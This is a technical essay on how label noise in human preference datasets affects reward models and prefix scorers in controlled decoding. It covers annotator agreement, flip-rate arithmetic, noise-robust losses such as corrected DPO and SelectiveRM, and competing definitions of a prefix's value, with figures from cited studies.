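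Language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes when they act as annotators. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, while human annotators agreed on nearly 80%. By the formula, the models would be the more careful judges, but shared mistakes could also explain their higher agreement.

The formula also underestimates the average flip rate when the rate varies between pairs. If half the pairs have a flip rate of 0.05 and half have 0.40, the true average is 0.225, but the formula gives 0.17 from the overall agreement of 71%. It assumes both annotators are equally reliable, which is doubtful when one is an expert and the other a crowdworker.

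### Agreement in practice

The early figures on pairs come mostly from summarization and chat. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that annotators agreed only 38% and 46% of the time on two tasks, but they chose among four options, so chance agreement was 25% and the formula for pairs doesn't apply. In the summarization study a year later, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs (± 4 points), no better than their annotators did. Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the pairs, so much of the disagreement did not reflect firm differences in taste, though some researchers may have deferred to their colleagues.

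The agreement rate for Anthropic's labels is the most relevant one for prefix scorers, because the controlled decoding experiment trained its reward model on those labels. Bai and colleagues compared their own judgements with crowdworkers' on about 320 samples and found average agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. They had chosen the workers for writing ability rather than label quality. At one stage about 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could have affected much of it.

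With 320 samples, the 95% margin on the agreement rate is about 5 points, so the implied flip rate could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30. This range assumes researchers and crowdworkers are equally reliable. If the researchers had a flip rate of 0.16, the crowdworkers' would be 0.31, and if the researchers were never wrong, it would be 0.37. On the other hand, Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

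Agreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they judged them together. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) gave annotators of legal answers a detailed scoring guide and found agreement of around 80%. That figure comes from only 5% of the 1,331 pairs, or about 67, so its margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points.

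| Study | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two annotators | 72% | 0.17 |
| Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a crowdworker | 63% | 0.25 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | Two crowdworkers | 61.65% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Two crowdworkers | 69.00% | 0.19 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Two crowdworkers | 66.53% | 0.21 |
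| *LegalRewardBench* | Two annotators with a scoring guide | about 80% | 0.11 |

Most of these designs can't separate near-ties from mistakes, but Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, let annotators call a pair equal. Trained experts and a group hired from the general public judged 209 pairs, on prompts ranging from general knowledge to mathematics. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. When Yan and colleagues excluded "equal" verdicts, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so ties were probably common. Even so, the result suggests that much of the apparent noise in forced choices comes from pairs whose responses are about equally good.

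*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test that rules out disagreement between people as a source of noise. Ten participants compared chatbot replies to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%, with a change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. If people repeat their own choices only about two-thirds of the time, low agreement between different people isn't surprising. Participants were consistent in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons this difference could be chance, but it suggests that Bai and colleagues removed some noise when they discarded the weakest preferences.

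### When inconsistency leans one way

Random inconsistency would matter less if it averaged out over many annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether it does on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Some prompts were paraphrases of each other, and in 16.7% of comparisons between paraphrases, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

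The less consistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, rating prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because their errors don't cancel out.

This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong. Removing annotators can reverse a close vote by chance, and some of those removed may have held sincere but lenient views. The scale may also explain part of the pattern, since an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators rated single prompts, so the figure isn't a flip rate for preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such annotators would produce a better reward model.

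### Why a flagged label is not a proven error

Agreement studies cover at most a few hundred pairs, but software can check a whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit, done with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. The paper uses the audit to motivate a training method that ignores suspect samples.

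| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Anthropic's labels look about eleven times as noisy as HelpSteer's, but much of the difference may come from the form of the data. The audit treats each prompt and response as a separate sample with its own label. This suits HelpSteer, whose annotators rated responses one at a time. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared two responses, and the audit's 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons that Bai and colleagues list, so the audit seems to have split each pair into a "good" response and a "bad" one. If a crowdworker compares two good poems, one of them still gets labeled "bad". A classifier that sees only that poem will reasonably call it good, and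 the tool will flag the label even though the crowdworker made no mistake. SHP, which infers preferences between Reddit comments from users' votes, also consists of comparisons, and its estimated share of noisy labels is even higher.

The reward model's accuracy is another reason not to read 38.97% as a flip rate. No model can predict random flips, so if 39% of the labels were flipped at random, no model could match more than 61% of held-out labels. The reward model in the controlled decoding experiment matched 70.9%, so random flips can't affect much more than 29% of the labels. The total share of wrong labels could be higher only if the other errors followed a pattern that the model had learned.

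An audit is also likely to miss errors of that kind. If most annotators favour long responses, the classifier will learn the same preference, and labels that favour the longer response will look correct. The tool may then flag the label of a careful annotator who chose the shorter, better response. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail when noise resembles the patterns of clean data. A better estimate would require several people to rejudge random samples of flagged and unflagged pairs, using a clear standard for which response is better.

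## What label noise does to a reward model and to a scorer trained on it

In the controlled decoding experiment, Mudgal and colleagues trained the reward model on one set of Anthropic's preference labels and used another set to test the accuracy of the reward model and the scorers. Errors in the test labels distort the measured accuracies, while errors in the training labels change the reward model and therefore the scores that the scorers learn to predict. Most of the arithmetic below assumes a flip rate of 0.2, the low end of the range implied by how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers.

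### Errors in the test labels

Let a be a model's true accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Suppose test labels flip at rate e, whether or not the model is right. The model matches a label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. So

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

and therefore

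a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

At a flip rate of e = 0.2, the reward model's measured accuracy of 0.709 corresponds to a true accuracy of about 0.85, and CD-Q's 0.631 to about 0.72. The measured gap of 7.8 points therefore corresponds to a true gap of about 13 points. At e = 0.25, the true accuracies would be 0.92 and 0.76, nearly 16 points apart. Random flips multiply every expected gap by 1 − 2e, so they can shrink a real difference, but two equally accurate models would still get the same expected score at any flip rate.

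The formula fails if the wrong labels follow a pattern that one model has learned. Suppose that on 8% of pairs, annotators reliably choose a longer but worse response. The reward model learned from the same kind of annotator, so it may choose the longer response too, and the test labels will count that choice as correct. A scorer without this bias would choose the better response on those pairs and lose 8 points of accuracy. That could produce the whole gap, but only if the scorer had accurately copied everything about its reward model except its biases, which seems unlikely.

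### Errors in the training labels

The same formula describes what flips do to the training data. If careful annotators would prefer response A with probability p, the share of labels that favour A is

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With enough data, a reward model trained on these labels learns p′ instead of p. For any flip rate below 0.5, p′ is above one half whenever p is, so the preferred side stays the same. But the margin between the two scores shrinks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the margin is the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). The table shows the effect at e = 0.2.

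| True preference | True margin | Preference in the labels | Learned margin | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

When 20% of labels are flipped, the learned margin can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, no matter how clear the true preference is. Flips therefore shrink the margins of clear preferences by a much larger factor than those of close ones.

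This compression doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher. It matters more for the prefix scorers in controlled decoding, because they learn to predict the size of the reward, and tokenwise control uses that size. At λ = 1, a difference of 2.20 between two tokens' values multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued token over the other by 9, while a difference of 1.05 multiplies them by less than 3. A developer could raise λ to compensate, but no single λ would be right for both close and clear choices. Blockwise control is less affected because it only picks the block with the highest score.

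Smaller margins also make the ranking harder to learn. If a scorer gives both responses in a pair their average reward, its squared error is proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin cuts that error to a quarter. In the earlier illustration, differences between responses to the same prompt made up only 6% of the variance in rewards. If flips halve those differences and leave the variation between prompts alone, the share falls to about 1.5%. Learning which response is better then reduces the scorer's error even less.

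This is more complicated in Mudgal and colleagues' experiment because their reward is a log-probability, which flattens out for good responses. If label flips halve the underlying scores of two good responses from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1.5, the difference between their rewards grows from 0.08 to 0.11. For two bad responses with scores of −3 and −2, the same halving shrinks the difference from 0.92 to 0.39. The net effect on their scorers could go either way.

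### From fresh noise to fixed error

Random label flips are independent of each other, so the errors average out as the reward model trains on more data. On close pairs, flips reduce the signal in each label to 1 − 2e = 0.6 times its usual strength, so reaching the same precision takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels as it would with clean ones.

No dataset is large enough to remove all of the reward model's errors. The errors that remain when its training ends are fixed, and they become wrong targets for the scorer.

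Suppose a half-written goldfish poem has a true value of 1.2. The rewards of its possible endings vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward model overrates all of them by 0.5 because they are long. If the developer averages n rollouts, the expected squared error of the target is

0.7²/n + 0.5².

The typical error is 0.61 with 4 rollouts and 0.50 with 400. It never goes below 0.50, because more rollouts reduce sampling noise but not bias. A bias that raised every candidate's value by 0.5 would cancel out in the decoding rule, but a bias towards length won't cancel if some candidates lead to longer poems than others.

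*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for models that learn from a few human labels and many labels supplied by a frozen teacher model. When a model trains on teacher labels alone, the expected squared error of each update is the teacher's squared bias plus a variance, and adding teacher labels reduces only the variance. Estimating the bias requires human labels on some examples that the teacher has also labelled. Removing the bias completely adds variance, because the correction is estimated from the small human sample. The method therefore accepts some bias in return for less variance and adjusts the balance during training.

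They tested it on reward models with human labels for 5% of the training pairs. Human labels alone gave 66% accuracy. Adding uncorrected labels from a teacher that agreed with people on 82% of pairs raised accuracy to 71%, but adding them from a teacher that agreed on only 66% lowered it to 64%. Their method reached 76% with the first teacher and 73% with the second. It also reached 71% with a randomly initialised teacher whose agreement was 50%. That teacher's labels carry no information about human preferences, so some of the method's advantage must come from something else, perhaps steadier training.

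In controlled decoding, a frozen reward model supplies the scorer's training targets. The scorer is trained without human labels, so its training provides no way to identify which targets are wrong.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped a random share of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They found little effect on performance until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. At 30%, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, where the other three models kept 89% to 93%. If that model's peak was 70%, its accuracy fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

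Confidence changed more consistently. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as expected from the formula for p′. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of the labels. The model trained on unaltered labels had been overconfident, and the flips happened to counteract this. A scorer trained on the better-calibrated model would still have smaller differences to learn from.

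Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the margins of two reward models using Anthropic's data. Flipping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). These rates are roughly in line with the formula, which predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and about 19% for pairs with a true preference of 0.90. But the formula doesn't include model size, and the twofold difference between the models suggests that size, architecture or training also matters.

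Random label flips also produced a consistent error in Wu's experiment. With half the labels flipped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the reward model's scores weren't random. They depended more on length, and the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. When Wu used this model to choose the best of up to 64 responses, the model trained on unflipped labels scored the choices no higher than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses.

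The effect of flipped labels depends heavily on which pairs are flipped. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. Human errors are also concentrated on close pairs, but they should do less damage than Wu's reversals. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model a consistent false rule. Annotators who can't tell two responses apart will split about evenly, which teaches it that the responses are about equal.

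Label noise did less damage in a test that used random labels instead of reversed ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the original labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. It scored 0.757 with half the labels replaced at random and 0.532 with all of them replaced. With half replaced, it kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. For binary labels, replacing half at random amounts to a flip rate of 0.25, because half the random labels are correct by chance.

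In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how reward models improve with more data, with and without label noise. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and had it label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. In the noiseless version, the label always favored the response with the higher reward. In the noisy version, they drew each label once at random, with the Bradley-Terry probability, and kept it throughout training. The noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones on 33.6% of the pairs.

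Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to choose among as many as 8,192 responses. With or without noise, the largest gain in true reward grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of labelled pairs. This growth is slow, since going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it, but these percentages measure only how well the curve fits, not how much reward was lost to noise.

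An annotator who picks each response with its Bradley-Terry probability behaves exactly as the reward model's loss assumes. The labels contradict the noiseless order mostly on close pairs, and on average they still imply the right margins. The 33.6% is therefore not equivalent to a flip rate of 0.336, because uniform flips also affect clear pairs and shrink their margins. The result shows that a reward model can learn from data in which a third of the labels contradict the true order, provided that the contradictions arise from this kind of annotator.

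### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is known, changing the loss can undo the shrinkage. Most work on such corrections concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely it has become since training began, but it also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so the same corrections apply to reward models.

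*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a corrected loss for DPO. For each pair, one computes the loss with the label as given and the loss with the label reversed, then combines them:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss as given − e × loss reversed] / (1 − 2e).

To see why this works, let T be the loss with the unflipped label and F the loss with the flipped one. The label is unflipped with probability 1 − e, so the average corrected loss is

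[(1 − e)((1 − e)T − eF) + e((1 − e)F − eT)] / (1 − 2e).

The terms in F cancel, and those in T add up to (1 − 2e)T, so dividing by 1 − 2e leaves T. At e = 0.2, each label has a weight of 1.33 and its opposite has a weight of −0.33. The correction is right on average, but the larger weights also magnify chance differences in a finite dataset. Those differences also become fixed errors once the reward model is frozen.

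Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but further shrinks margins that label noise has already reduced. At e = 0.2, a true preference of 0.90 appears in the labels as 0.74, and smoothing moves the model's target to 0.64. The margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05 because of the noise, then to 0.59 because of smoothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a different correction. Let m be the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and let k = e/(1 − e). Their loss is

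−log[(exp(m) + k) / (exp(m) + 1)].

With k = 0 this is the ordinary loss. Raising k to 0.25 greatly reduces the effect of pairs that the model confidently ranks against the label. At m = −4, the gradient that raises the margin has size 0.98 under the ordinary loss, close to its maximum of 1, but only 0.05 with k = 0.25. Pairs near m = −0.7 then have the most effect on training. This limits the damage from wrong labels on clear pairs, but it could also keep correct labels from fixing the model's confident mistakes.

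Developers can't observe the true flip rate in practice, so Wang and colleagues treat k as a setting to tune. Their proof that guessing too high does no harm assumes that the true preference is certain (p = 1). When the true preference is 0.90, guessing too high inflates the margin. If the real flip rate is 0.20 and the developer assumes 0.25, the corrected preference is (0.74 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.98, and the margin becomes 3.89 instead of 2.20. If the developer assumes 0.30, the corrected preference is 1.1, which is not a valid probability, and training pushes the margin up without limit. The agreement data for Anthropic's labels are compatible with any flip rate from 0.20 to 0.30.

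Such a mistake is harmless for a classifier because the ranking doesn't change, but a prefix scorer would learn the inflated margins. Loss correction can therefore give the scorer rewards of the right size only if the developer knows the flip rate quite precisely and the rate is the same for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) relaxes the second condition by giving each example its own flip rate, but the developer then has many more rates to estimate.

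### Learning how much to trust each label

Another approach gives suspect labels less weight. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) first work out the ideal weights in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. If labels that favour response A have weight g⁺ and labels that favour B have weight g⁻, the learned margin changes by ln(g⁺/g⁻). In the running example, flipped labels reduce the margin from 2.20 to 1.05, so labels that favour the preferred response need 3.2 times the weight of the others to restore it.

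Nobody knows the true margins, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights, without needing clean labels. The network takes as input the sum and the difference of the two responses' scores. At each step, the procedure makes a trial update to the language model using the current weights. It then translates some prompts from English to Chinese and back, and checks whether the updated model still prefers the same responses, counting only pairs on which the model is fairly confident. The procedure adjusts the weighting network to make these preferences more consistent, and then makes the real update to the language model.

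They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of Anthropic's labels, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method, and had GPT-5.1 compare each model's replies to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by standard DPO. A score of 1 means wins and losses balance, and 2 means the method won every time.

| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
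| Corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO* | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr.DPO, a fixed rule from robust optimisation | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Learned weights | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Label smoothing did worse than standard DPO at every flip rate, and the corrected loss did better, both here and on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts. On Anthropic's data, learned weights did best at 30% flips. At 40%, they led Dr.DPO by only three net wins out of 800, because the network could hardly tell flipped labels from unflipped ones. Unflipped labels had an average weight of 0.52 and flipped ones 0.50, compared with 0.54 and 0.39 at 20% flips. The unflipped labels include errors that were already in Anthropic's data.

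The method rewards consistency, so it can't expose a shared bias. For example, a model that favours long responses will still favour them after the prompt has been translated into Chinese and back. A prefix scorer would inherit that bias. The scorer might benefit from the method's handling of randomly flipped labels, but DPO produces no separate reward model for it to learn from. A developer would have to apply the weights to reward-model training or use DPO's implied scores as rewards, and Qu and colleagues tested neither.

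### Leaving out labels that disagree with their neighbours

Pan and colleagues do train a reward model. Their method, SelectiveRM, assumes that similar responses should have similar ratings, and uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Each training step has four parts:

1. A frozen language model turns every prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning.
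2. The reward model predicts a rating for each response.
3. The method computes the cost of matching each labelled response with each prediction. The cost is low if the two texts are similar and the label is close to the predicted rating.
4. It finds the cheapest matching that uses only a fraction κ of the data, and trains the reward model on those matches.

With κ = 1, the method must match every label, including the wrong ones, but with κ = 0.8 it can leave out the fifth that are hardest to match. A "bad" label among similar responses rated "good" is hard to match, so it tends to be left out. The best κ is roughly one minus the flip rate, so choosing it again requires some idea of how noisy the labels are.

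Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the squared error of the predicted ratings on unflipped test data. They compared SelectiveRM with fifteen other methods for handling label noise, including a loss correction that estimates the error rates.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
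| ILDE, the strongest rival | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The improvement over no repair is substantial on two of the datasets, but the improvement over the best competing method is small. Most of the gain comes from leaving out labels. On HelpSteer, a version that left out labels without comparing the texts already reached 0.065.

This repair is the most promising of the three for a prefix scorer, because it gives each finished response a score and the test measures errors in the size of that score. Pan and colleagues also used their reward model to train language models for safety. Safety scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for one model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for another. But they trained with GRPO, which has no critic, so the results don't show whether a value predictor would learn more from the repaired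 rewards.

It is also unclear whether SelectiveRM would work on Anthropic's labels. Like the software audit of those labels, it treats each response as a separate sample with its own rating, which Pan and colleagues reduced to "high" or "low". Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in Anthropic's pairs are often very similar. If one goldfish poem is labelled "chosen" and a nearly identical one "rejected", SelectiveRM would treat the contrast as a sign of error, even though the label was meant to record that contrast. The method would need to compare whole pairs with each other. Like learned weights, it also can't remove a bias that all the neighbours share.

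### How much a scorer could gain from a perfect reward model

All these repairs can improve the scorer's targets before training starts, but the scorer must still learn to reproduce them. The accuracy check gives a rough idea of how far it would fall short. If CD-Q agrees with its reward model equally often whether the reward model is right or wrong, the two ranked about 81% of the test pairs the same way. Random flips in the test labels don't change that estimate, because they pull both accuracies toward 50% by the same factor.

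If the reward model were perfect and the scorer still agreed with it 81% of the time, the scorer's true accuracy would rise from 72% to 81%. On test labels with a flip rate of 0.2, measured accuracy would be 80% for the reward model and 69% for the scorer. The measured gap would grow from 7.8 points to about 11, and the scorer would still fall short of the original reward model's 70.9%.

Cleaner labels might change how often the scorer agrees with the reward model. Restoring the reward margins between responses would increase the training penalty when the scorer confuses two of them, and a reward model that has learned fewer accidental patterns might be easier to imitate. Cleaner labels could narrow the gap between the two models only if they raised agreement through effects like these.

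## What the value of an unfinished response is and how well a prefix can predict it

A prefix scorer has to forecast the reward of text that doesn't exist yet, which is hard for two reasons even with perfect labels and a perfect reward model. First, researchers often call several different forecasts "value", and these can rank the same two prefixes in opposite orders. Second, a half-written poem can end well or badly, so no scorer can predict every ending.

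### Four scores for one prefix

Earlier, four sampled endings of a goldfish poem had rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The table treats them as the only possible endings, all equally likely, and adds two simpler cases. Prefix A always leads to a poem with a reward of 0.6, while prefix B leads to one with a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

| Quantity | Definition | Goldfish prefix | A | B |
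|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model applied to the prefix | r(prefix) | could be anything | could be anything | could be anything |
| Mean future reward | E[r] | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Exponentially weighted value, λ = 1 | (1/λ) ln E[exp(λr)] | 1.38 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Best reachable reward | max r | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The averages are over endings the base model would write. A has the higher mean reward, but B has the higher best reachable reward. The exponentially weighted value depends on λ, the number that sets how strongly the decoder follows the scorer. It is close to the mean when λ is near zero and approaches the best reachable reward as λ grows. In this example, it is higher for A when λ is below about 0.82 and higher for B when λ is above that.

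The first row has no fixed entries because the reward model was never trained to score prefixes. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses may assign arbitrary scores to prefixes. The loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so two reward models can fit the labels equally well and still score every prefix differently.

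Real reward models may do better than this worst case, because a finished sentence resembles a finished response. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* argues that reward models stay accurate on text that ends at a natural break, and that their scores there approximate the mean future reward. If so, a developer who cuts the text at natural breaks doesn't need to train a separate scorer.

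Rashid and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared methods on Anthropic's dialogues. A method that applied an ordinary reward model after every token averaged a reward of 1.41, while the cascade method averaged 1.92. The standard errors were nearly 0.2, and the cascade method also rejects segments that score too low, so the choice of cutting points may not explain the whole difference.

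### Why steering a whole response calls for an exponential average

Controlled decoding scores a prefix by its mean future reward. That is the right choice if the decoder adjusts one token and leaves the rest to the base model, but it normally steers the later tokens too. After prefix B, it can push the poem towards the ending worth 1, so B is worth more than its mean of 0.5.

To see what the decoder needs instead, suppose the developer could reweight whole responses. The best trade-off between expected reward and divergence from the base model, both measured over the full response, gives each response a probability proportional to

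(base probability of the response) × exp(λr).

To write such a response one token at a time, the decoder must give each token a probability proportional to the total weight of all the responses that begin that way. This equals

(base probability of the token) × E[exp(λr) | prefix with that token added].

The second factor is exp(λU), where U is the exponentially weighted value from the table. The rule therefore has the same form as controlled decoding, with U in place of the mean V. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to build a prefix scorer, and *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) derives it as a way to sample from a reweighted language model. Zhao and colleagues' analysis also implies that both of controlled decoding's training losses would yield the exponential average if exp(λr) replaced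 the final reward.

Suppose λ = 2 and the base model begins with A or B equally often. A decoder that uses the mean chooses A 55% of the time, while one that uses the exponentially weighted value chooses B 56% of the time. Both steer strongly towards the good ending after choosing B. The mean decoder gets an average reward of 0.73 with a divergence of 0.15, and the exponentially weighted decoder gets 0.76 with a divergence of 0.19. On the combined objective, λ times the reward minus the divergence, the mean decoder scores 1.30 and the exponentially weighted decoder scores 1.32.

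The loss is small here, but it can be much larger. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The mean rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so as λ increases, controlled decoding converges to the first branch and a reward of 0.1. Decoding with the exponentially weighted value instead converges to the second branch and a reward of 1.

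Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, which considers one token at a time, is more restrictive than one for whole responses. But they compare methods by divergence over whole responses, which they point out favours methods such as PPO that directly optimize the trade-off between reward and that divergence. Their proof that controlled decoding is optimal applies only to the token-by-token objective.

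Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of value on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and there is no label noise.

| Base model and task | Accuracy of base model | With mean value | With *Q♯* | Divergence, mean value | Divergence, *Q♯* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school problems | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, competition problems | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
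| Llama 3.1 8B, competition problems | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The differences in accuracy are modest, and the choice of value may not fully explain them. *Q♯* also collects new training text with its current scorer and learns the whole distribution of rewards instead of one number. When Zhou and colleagues removed each feature separately, accuracy fell by about one or two points.

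The differences in divergence are larger, and simple arithmetic suggests why. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a prefix leads to a correct answer with probability p, then

exp(λU) = 1 + p(e^λ − 1).

The exponentially weighted value rises with p, so it ranks every pair of prefixes the same way as the mean value. The two differ only in how strongly they favor the better prefix. Take two equally likely tokens with success chances of 0.7 and 0.3, and let λ = 10, the usual setting for *Q♯*. The mean value makes the better token 55 times as likely as the other. The exponentially weighted value makes it 2.3 times as likely, which is almost exactly 0.7 / 0.3. For large λ, the exponentially weighted rule becomes the one Yang and Klein used in *FUDGE*, which multiplies each token's probability by its chance of success.

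### The case for the best reachable reward

Rashid and colleagues go further and argue that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the base model at all. The developer wants to improve the base model, so how that model usually completes a prefix is a poor measure of the prefix's value. In their example from earlier, a prefix that leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance has a lower mean reward than one that always leads to 4, although only the first can lead to the best response.

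They make a related objection to the method in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. That method trains a reward model directly on prefixes and gives each prefix the label of its finished response. These prefix labels can be misleading even when every label on the finished responses is correct. Suppose the best response beats a second one, which beats two poor ones, and the poor ones begin with the same words as the best. The shared opening is then on the winning side once and the losing side twice, so the model learns that this opening has only a one-in-three chance of beating the second response's opening.

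Their own method, FaRMA, scores a prefix by the best response that could follow it. Searching all possible responses would be impossible, so training enforces a rule between neighbouring prefixes:

V(prefix) = the highest V among the prefixes one token longer.

Training alternates between applying the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of finished responses and reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the rule on prefixes of preferred responses. The network scores every possible next token in a single pass, which makes the maximum quick to compute and speeds up decoding. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a prefix that can lead to the best response will score at least as high as any other.

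Controlled decoding fails that test, but it has a different objective. If the base model writes the rest unaided, the prefix that can lead to 6 earns 0 on average, so choosing the other prefix is correct. If the decoder keeps steering, the exponentially weighted value already favours the prefix that can lead to 6 whenever λ is above about 0.34. That value still gives less weight to an excellent ending if the base model would rarely write it. The objection therefore applies to developers who want the highest reward however far the output diverges from the base model, but it is weaker for those who want to stay close to that model.

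The best reachable reward, taken as a strict maximum, is also almost the same for good and bad openings, because nearly any opening can lead to an excellent response if enough text may follow. For example, a dull first line about a goldfish could be followed by an apology and a brilliant new poem. A scorer that uses this value therefore gives little help in choosing between openings.

In tests, FaRMA did much better than controlled decoding. These are the average rewards and the total times to generate all the responses:

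| Method | Reward, Reddit summaries | Reward, Anthropic dialogues | Minutes, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 1.24 | 27 |
| Cascade method | 1.73 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 | 5 |

The averages cover 100 summaries and 50 dialogues, with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.19. FaRMA's lead over controlled decoding is too large to be chance, but it can't be attributed to the new definition of value alone, because the two scorers also had different architectures and training data. FaRMA learned directly from human preference labels, while the controlled decoding scorer learned from a reward model's scores. The cascade method, which doesn't train a value function, also beat controlled decoding on both tasks.

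### How much a prefix reveals about its ending

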